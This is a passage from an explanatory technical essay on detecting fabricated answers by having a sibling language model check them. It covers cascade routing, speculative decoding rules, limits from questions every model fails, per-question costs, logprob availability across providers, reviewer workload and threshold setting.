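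Suppose the small model proposes "1923", and the system accepts a year only if the large model gives it at least half the probability of its top choice. If the large model gives 1931 a probability of 0.95 and 1923 only 0.02, the threshold is 0.475, and the system almost always replaces "1923". If the large model doesn't know the date and gives 0.02 to each of 50 years, including 1923, the threshold is only 0.01. The system then accepts "1923", and the user reads a guess that neither model had good reason to make.

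Accepting "1923" makes sense if the aim is accuracy with little computation. Ordinary speculative decoding would reject it about 98% of the time in both cases, but in the second the replacement would be just another guess. Narasimhan and colleagues note that where both models do poorly, a system may do better to ignore their disagreement than to spend time on corrections. But someone trying to detect fabrications would want to keep that disagreement.

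Another of their rules compares only the two models' confidence. It uses the large model's distribution if the small model's highest probability is more than α below the large model's. With α at 0.1, it would keep the small model's "1923", which has a probability of 0.9, even when the large model gives "1931" a probability of 0.95, because the gap is only 0.05.

These methods need token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, which many commercial services don't offer. *RLM-Cascade* (2026) works with complete responses instead. It runs both models on the same request and uses a verdict reached at runtime as feedback. It can therefore be used across providers, but the large model has to run even on easy questions.

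### Why a cascade can pass on a fabrication

An accurate cascade escalates questions on which the large model is likely to do better, and these are not always the questions on which the small model is likely to be wrong. Bouchard shows that, at the best thresholds for a given budget, the last question escalated at each level brings the same expected gain in accuracy per unit of cost. Suppose that, at some budget, escalation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 10 percentage points:

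| Type of fact | Small model right | Large model right | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 95% | 97% | 2 points | Keep small answer |
| Moderately obscure | 30% | 80% | 50 points | Escalate |
| Very obscure | 3% | 6% | 3 points | Keep small answer |

The cascade treats the first and last rows alike, although the small model's answers are nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other. Two of Bouchard's nine scores are trained to predict this gain directly, so they would tend to keep the small model's answers in both rows. A score based on the small model's confidence might also escalate the very obscure questions, but the user would then usually get the large model's guess.

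Bouchard also derives a formula for how much a score improves on random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates. For two models it is

average gain = *a*ₛ(1 − *a*ₛ)(*A*ₛ − ½) − *a*ₗ(1 − *a*ₗ)(*A*ₗ − ½)

Here *a*ₛ and *a*ₗ are the accuracies of the small and large models. *A*ₛ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers, and *A*ₗ is the AUROC of the same confidence for the large model's answers. For siblings with accuracies of 60% and 80% and an *A*ₛ of 0.8, the average gain is 7.2 points if the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's errors (*A*ₗ = 0.5). The gain falls to 4.0 points if the confidence partly predicts those errors (*A*ₗ = 0.7), because the system escalates more questions that the large model also gets wrong.

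Bouchard simulated confidence scores, holding their AUROC for the first model's own answers at 0.9 while making them depend increasingly on how many of the other models failed the question. As this dependence grew, the gain over random escalation on SimpleQA fell from 3.2 points to −1.8, which matches the formula's prediction. The real confidence scores in the two-model cascades had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80.

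Routing questions in a cascade and detecting fabrication favour different scores. If a score flags a question that is hard for every model, a cascade wastes money by sending it to the large model, which can't help. The same flag is useful for detecting fabrication because it suggests that neither model's answer deserves trust. A cascade could also use the flag if it were allowed to withhold an answer, but plain accuracy gives no credit for withholding.

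#### A thousand questions through a cascade

The earlier example shows where the false answers end up. In it, the large model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the small one gets 600. Suppose a confidence test escalates 225 of the small model's 400 wrong answers and 75 of its 600 right ones, which is 30% of the questions and gives an average cost of 4. Suppose also that the test's results give no further information about which questions the large model gets wrong.

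| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's answer kept | 525 | 175 |
| Large model's answer used | 205 | 95 |
| Total | 730 | 270 |

The cascade is right on 73% of questions, compared with 66% for random escalation at the same cost. Of its 270 errors, 175 are small-model answers that the large model never checked. Comparing the two models' answers on those questions would expose 133 of these errors, but the large model would have to answer all 700 questions that the cascade did not escalate.

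Comparing the two existing answers after escalation takes almost no extra computation, but it may mislead. In this example, the siblings agree on 124 of the 300 escalated questions, and 44% of those shared answers are wrong. When they disagree, only 23% of the large model's answers are wrong. Agreement goes with more errors here because the cascade escalates questions on which the small model tends to be wrong. If the siblings shared 32 errors in the original 1,000 questions instead of 96, the usual pattern would return, with 20% of the large model's answers wrong after agreement and 36% after disagreement. An operator who wants to use the small model's discarded answers should therefore measure their value on escalated questions, not on all questions.

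### Questions that no model answers correctly

A cascade can't return a right answer that none of its models gave, however good the test is. Chen states that accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This limit also applies to majority votes and to routers, which choose a model before any model answers.

In the worked example, both siblings are wrong on 160 questions, so no cascade of the two can exceed 84% accuracy. The large model alone reaches 80%, so a cascade can gain at most 4 points. To reach 84%, a test would have to escalate all 240 questions that only the large model gets right and none of the 40 that only the small model gets right. Escalating only those 240 would give the lowest average cost, 3.4, but the user would then receive the small model's wrong answers to the 160 questions without the large model having checked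 them.

Chen measured β with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Test | Questions that every model failed | 95% confidence interval | Limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 5.2% (17 of 330) | 3.0–8.1% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 7.9% (5 of 63) | 2.6–17.6% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond science questions, multiple choice | 0% (0 of 130) | up to 3% | 100% |
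| GPQA Diamond, free response | 12.7% (10 of 79) | 6.2–22.0% | 87.3% |

The last two rows suggest that question format matters a great deal. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, joint failure rose from about zero to 12.7%. Lucky guesses probably explain much of this. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is about one in three million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can answer without guessing. The Colombian law questions, which at least one model nearly always got right, have the same problem.

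The mathematics figure may be too high. Chen elsewhere groups MATH-500 with tests that current models have nearly solved, yet the best model here scored only 83.6%. A program marked the answers, and Chen acknowledges that it can penalize wordy ones, so some of the 17 joint failures may be correct answers that it failed to recognize.

Researchers often use the correlation between each pair's errors to judge whether models will combine well. Chen proves that, for three or more models, these correlations can't determine β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. For 67 models on MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to these correlations predicted a β of 2.1%, less than half the observed value. For a pair of siblings, the two accuracies and the correlation are enough to determine how often both are wrong.

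Chen's correlations suggest that using a sibling instead of a model from another family lowers the limit slightly. Across a mix of mathematics and general-knowledge tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. For two models with accuracies of 60% and 80%, these correlations imply limits of 81.6% and 83.0%, respectively. On a harder set of questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38, so the limits would be nearly equal.

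Getting close to the limit is difficult even when there is room for improvement. On the mixed tests, the best of 15 models got 92.3% right and the limit was 96.7%. Chen trained a router to pick a model for each question, but it captured only about 9% of the possible gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When GPT-5 mini was given a summary of each model's strengths and asked to do the same job, it chose the best overall model for every question.

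None of Chen's tests measured recall of obscure facts, where fabrication is most likely and joint failures are probably much more common. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o, the most accurate of Bouchard's eight models, answered only 38% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B, the cheapest, answered 4%. If every model in a cascade lacks the fact and none abstains, the user gets a false answer.

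## What does the check cost in deployment?

Running the check on a short answer usually costs less than a cent. Reviewing flagged answers can cost far more, because a person has to look into each one. An operator who can afford to run the larger sibling on every question also has to decide whether to check the small model's answer or simply use the larger model's.

### Reading is faster than writing

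Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model gives a 100-token answer to a 100-token question, and a 70-billion-parameter sibling checks it. At two operations per parameter per token, the larger model uses about 28 trillion operations to process the question and answer (2 × 70 billion × 200). It would use about the same number to process the question and generate its own 100-token answer.

A prefill is faster than writing an answer because the hardware has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory for each pass, which comes to 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. A prefill fetches them once for all 200 tokens, while writing 100 tokens means fetching them about 100 times. Servers narrow this gap by processing many users' requests together, so that each fetch serves all of them. Gorbett and Jana estimate that a full checker answer takes up to *T* times the resources of a prefill, where *T* is the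 number of tokens in the answer. That is reasonable as a count of passes but overstates the difference in operations.

The table uses prices and speeds from Groq's *On-demand Pricing for Tokens-as-a-Service* for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models belong to the same family but come from different releases. *Groq LLM API Cost Calculator* lists matching prices for July 2026. Each answer counts as a separate request, and the prefill is priced on the assumption that a host would charge for it as ordinary input.

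| Check | Operations (trillions) | Writing time | Extra memory for parameters | Price per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B reads the 8B model's answer | 28 | None | 140 GB | $0.12 |
| 70B writes one answer | 28 | 0.25 s | 140 GB | $0.14 |
| 70B writes ten answers | 280 | 0.25 s in parallel, 2.5 s in turn | 140 GB | $1.38 |
| 8B writes ten more answers | 32 | 0.12 s in parallel, 1.2 s in turn | None | $0.13 |

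The 8B model's original answer costs about a tenth as much as one from the 70B model. Sampling both models ten times, as Xue and colleagues did, would cost about $1.51 per 1,000 questions.

A prefill saves less waiting than the table suggests, because it can't finish until the target's answer is complete. A checker that generates its own answer can start as soon as the question arrives, and in this example it would finish only about 0.1 seconds after the target. Memory matters mainly to operators who run their own hardware. They need 156 GB for the two models' parameters, even if the large one checks only a few answers an hour.

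Speculative decoding already runs the large model, so comparing the two models' probabilities adds almost no computation. But the user receives the large model's answer, so this comparison uses the small model to check the large one. If the small model answers alone, checking its answer with the large model requires a full prefill, because the large model hasn't processed any of the text.

### Prices within one closed family

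According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as Astra (Willison, 2026). At these rates, 1,000 answers of the length above cost $1.20 from Sol and $4.80 from Astra. If each model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, charged as output, the totals rise to $11.20 and $44.80.

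Some siblings are much further apart in price. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra but $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Asking Luna every question that Astra answers would add 1% to the bill if both wrote the same amount. Checks that can wait are even cheaper, since OpenAI discounts eligible background requests by 30% for a two-hour completion window and 40% for an eight-hour window.

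### Which providers reveal token probabilities?

Comparing answers needs only text, which every service returns. Cross-model perplexity needs the checker's probabilities for text that another model wrote, and the main closed services mostly don't supply them. Gorbett and Jana say developers can add their signal to existing production systems without modification, but that is true only if the system can get those probabilities.

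OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning is switched off, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The probabilities cover only text that the model itself writes, so developers can read the probability of a one-word verdict such as "True" but can't score another model's paragraph. The feature has also been unreliable. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of several GPT-5 models got the chosen token's probability but often got a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives. Phalod's method would need those alternatives because it adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False".

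Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language guide to using Claude with software written for OpenAI's interface, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. Google has apparently withdrawn them for newer models. Dong (2025) announced the feature for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that it worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Another user, who started the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, found that requests that had worked until that day now failed, so a check that relies on a provider's probabilities can evidently stop working overnight.

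Likelihood checks are practical for open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, because operators who run these models can get probabilities for supplied text. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a discussion of Hugging Face's server software, the server returns these probabilities once the operator enables a setting at launch. With the newest closed models, an operator usually has to compare answers or ask for a verdict instead.

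### Why not just use the larger model's answer?

An operator who has paid for both siblings' answers should normally give the user the large model's, because it is better and adding a warning to the small model's answer doesn't make up for the difference.

Gorbett and Jana reply that a prefill avoids most of this expense, because the large model writes an answer only when the score is bad. Whether this saves money depends on the prices. The table assumes that the system escalates 30% of questions and that OpenAI would charge its input price to score supplied text, a service it doesn't currently offer.

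| Cost per 1,000 questions | Llama 8B and 70B | Sol and Astra, no reasoning | Sol and Astra, 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model answers all | $0.013 | $1.20 | $11.20 |
| Large model reads all | $0.118 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Large model answers 30% | $0.041 | $1.44 | $13.44 |
| Total | $0.172 | $4.24 | $26.24 |
| Large model answers all instead | $0.138 | $4.80 | $44.80 |

With the two Llama models, checking and escalating costs 25% more than using the large model for everything. Even without escalation, the small model's answer and the prefill together cost $0.131, so the operator would save only 5% and keep the less accurate answers. The check saves 41% in the last column, where the large model would otherwise write a long chain of reasoning. But a prefill gives the large model no chance to reason before it scores the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning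 recovers many facts that models have stored but can't recall directly, so the cheaper judgement may also be less accurate.

The objection is hardest to answer on multiple-choice questions, where cross-model perplexity beat the target's own entropy by the widest margin. The pass that gives the checker's probability for the target's letter also gives its probabilities for the other letters, so the operator already has the large model's own choice and could use it instead.

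A check makes more sense when the operator can't replace the target. A small model may have to run on a phone without a connection, or a company may have trained it for a particular job. The answers may also have gone out already, so the operator can only audit them. Suppose a service answers a million questions a day with Sol and sends 1,000 of them to Astra overnight. At the 40% discount this costs $2.88, or $26.88 with reasoning. If the models disagree on 34% of the sample, the margin of error is about three percentage points. An audit this size can reveal a rise in disagreement since last month, though it can't stop a particular fabrication.

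The remaining case is a small model checking a large one. This takes little extra compute, and the objection doesn't apply because the user already gets the better answer. However, most of the small sibling's flags in the worked example were false alarms.

### How many flags will people have to review?

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are fabricated. A check catches 70% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 20% of the good answers. For a yes-or-no test, those rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.75, which is typical for these methods. The check raises 350 correct flags and 1,900 false ones, so only 16% of the 2,250 flags are right. It misses the other 150 fabrications.

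| Fabricated answers | Fabrications caught | Good answers flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 20% | 2,250 | 16% |
| 500 | 90% | 20% | 2,350 | 19% |
| 500 | 70% | 5% | 825 | 42% |
| 100 | 70% | 20% | 2,050 | 3% |

Catching more fabrications barely changes the reviewers' workload, while cutting false alarms reduces it by more than half. When the target model improves, as in the last row, reviewers still get nearly as many flags but find a fabrication in only one of every 29.

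If each review takes three minutes, reviewing 2,250 flags takes about 112 hours and costs $3,375 at $30 an hour. Astra could answer all 10,000 questions for $48, or $448 with reasoning. But with the check, reviewers spend about 19 minutes for each fabrication they find, compared with an hour if they picked answers at random.

Having Sol check each flagged claim with a web search first can reduce the reviewers' load. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens the search returns. For two older models, it bills a fixed 8,000 tokens per search. If Sol read that many tokens per search, each search would cost about 2.6 cents, not counting the short verdict Sol writes afterward. Searching for all 2,250 flagged claims would cost about $59, which is less than a reviewer's pay for two hours. Reviewers could then concentrate on the claims the search contradicted or couldn't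 settle.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these checks produce a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold for flagging an answer. Operators usually mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, choose an acceptable false alarm rate, and set the threshold so that only that share of the right answers scores above it. The check's catch rate is the share of wrong answers that score above the threshold.

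A raw cross-model perplexity score is hard to interpret by itself. When Gorbett and Jana used Qwen2.5 7B to check Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the score averaged 97 on questions that both models got right and about 46,000 where only Llama was wrong. A few extreme values probably account for much of both averages, so neither is a sensible threshold. Without marked answers, an operator can still rank the scores and flag the highest fifth for review. In Gorbett and Jana's tests on MMLU, the fifth of answers with the lowest scores was 74 percentage points more accurate than the fifth with the highest. Flagging a fixed share lets the operator set the number of reviews, but not predict how many fabrications they will find.

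Fabrications are often too rare for a small sample to measure the catch rate well. If 5% of 400 marked answers are wrong, the operator has only 20 to measure it on. If the check catches 14 of them, the measured catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain because it is measured on the 380 correct answers.

Xue and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance can drop when their two-stage rule moves from the marked sample to new questions. With high probability, the AUROC falls by no more than 2ε, where

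ε = √((ln k₁ + ln k₂) ÷ n)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of candidate values tried for the two thresholds, and n is the smaller of the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers in the sample. With 20 candidates for each threshold and 80 wrong answers, ε is 0.27. If the AUROC on the sample were 0.85, the theorem would then guarantee only 0.30 on new questions, which is worse than chance. In the experiments, however, thresholds chosen on one set of questions worked nearly as well on other questions from the same source.

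Updating either model can make a threshold wrong. A new target may phrase the same facts differently, which raises cross-model perplexity without adding any errors. A new checker may refuse more questions or know more facts, which changes how often it disagrees. Operators don't always choose when models are updated. OpenAI, for instance, offers some models under names ending in "latest", which it redirects to newer models as they come out. Where a provider allows it, requesting a fixed version prevents unexpected updates. No one seems to have published a test of how far thresholds for sibling checks drift after an update. A sudden change in the daily share of flagged answers would be an easy sign to monitor for when to mark a new sample.

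### What else could the same money buy?

At Groq's prices, $0.12 to $0.14 per 1,000 questions buys, for each question, one prefill by the 70B model, one full answer from it, or ten more answers from the 8B model. No published study seems to compare all three at that budget. The closest evidence is Gorbett and Jana's test of recall without a supporting passage, where semantic entropy with ten samples did slightly better on average than answer agreement or cross-model perplexity. So resampling is a serious alternative to checking with a second model, although it can't reveal errors that the model repeats in every sample.

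Xue and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of repeated sampling levelled off after about three to five samples. Five samples from the 8B model cost $0.065 per 1,000 questions, which leaves enough of the budget to put about half of the questions to the 70B model. Xue and colleagues' two-stage rule got most of its gain at about that share.

A checker of the same size from another family costs about the same to run as a sibling, and in tests by Tan and colleagues it did only slightly better. The checker's design can affect the cost more than its family does. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token, so it needs less than a fifth of the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. It still needs about 93 GB of memory to hold all its parameters. Xue and colleagues found that Mixtral performed exceptionally well when the budget for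 checking was very small.

Once trained, probes on the target's internal states need the least extra computation of any option, because they add only a small calculation to activations the model already computes. Tan and colleagues found that probes also detect self-consistent errors much better than resampling does. But closed services don't give access to internal states, and whenever the target is updated, someone probably has to mark new answers and retrain the probe.

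Looking the claim up costs the most per answer of these automatic options. With Sol, it costs about $26 per 1,000 claims, more than five times as much as short answers from Astra. But it is the only option that brings in evidence from outside the models, so it could expose a false date that both siblings learned. Looking up only flagged claims costs less but misses those shared errors, so a system could also look up a random sample of the claims on which the siblings agree.

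### Do companies use such checks?

Some business leaders in the UK already compare AI systems informally, using one to check the facts in another's output, according to GWI research reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). In the same research, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. The consequences included delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%). These figures don't show whether cross-checking prevented any harm. The article's headline calls the practice "an accident waiting to happen", which seems fair if people treat agreement as proof.

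A survey reported by DIGIT found that 60% of AI users in the UK run the same prompt in several tools because the first output wasn't good enough. They are looking for a better answer and may never notice a fabrication that reads well. Quinn describes another survey of 1,000 decision-makers for UnlikelyAI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. It found that UK workers spend almost as long double-checking AI output as using it. If that is roughly right, a check that sends people thousands of false alarms would add to the time they already spend checking.

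None of these surveys distinguishes siblings from unrelated models, and people who use several tools are probably mostly comparing different companies' products. Nobody seems to have published an account of a company that routinely compares siblings to detect fabrication, with figures for how many fabrications it catches and how much reviewing this takes.
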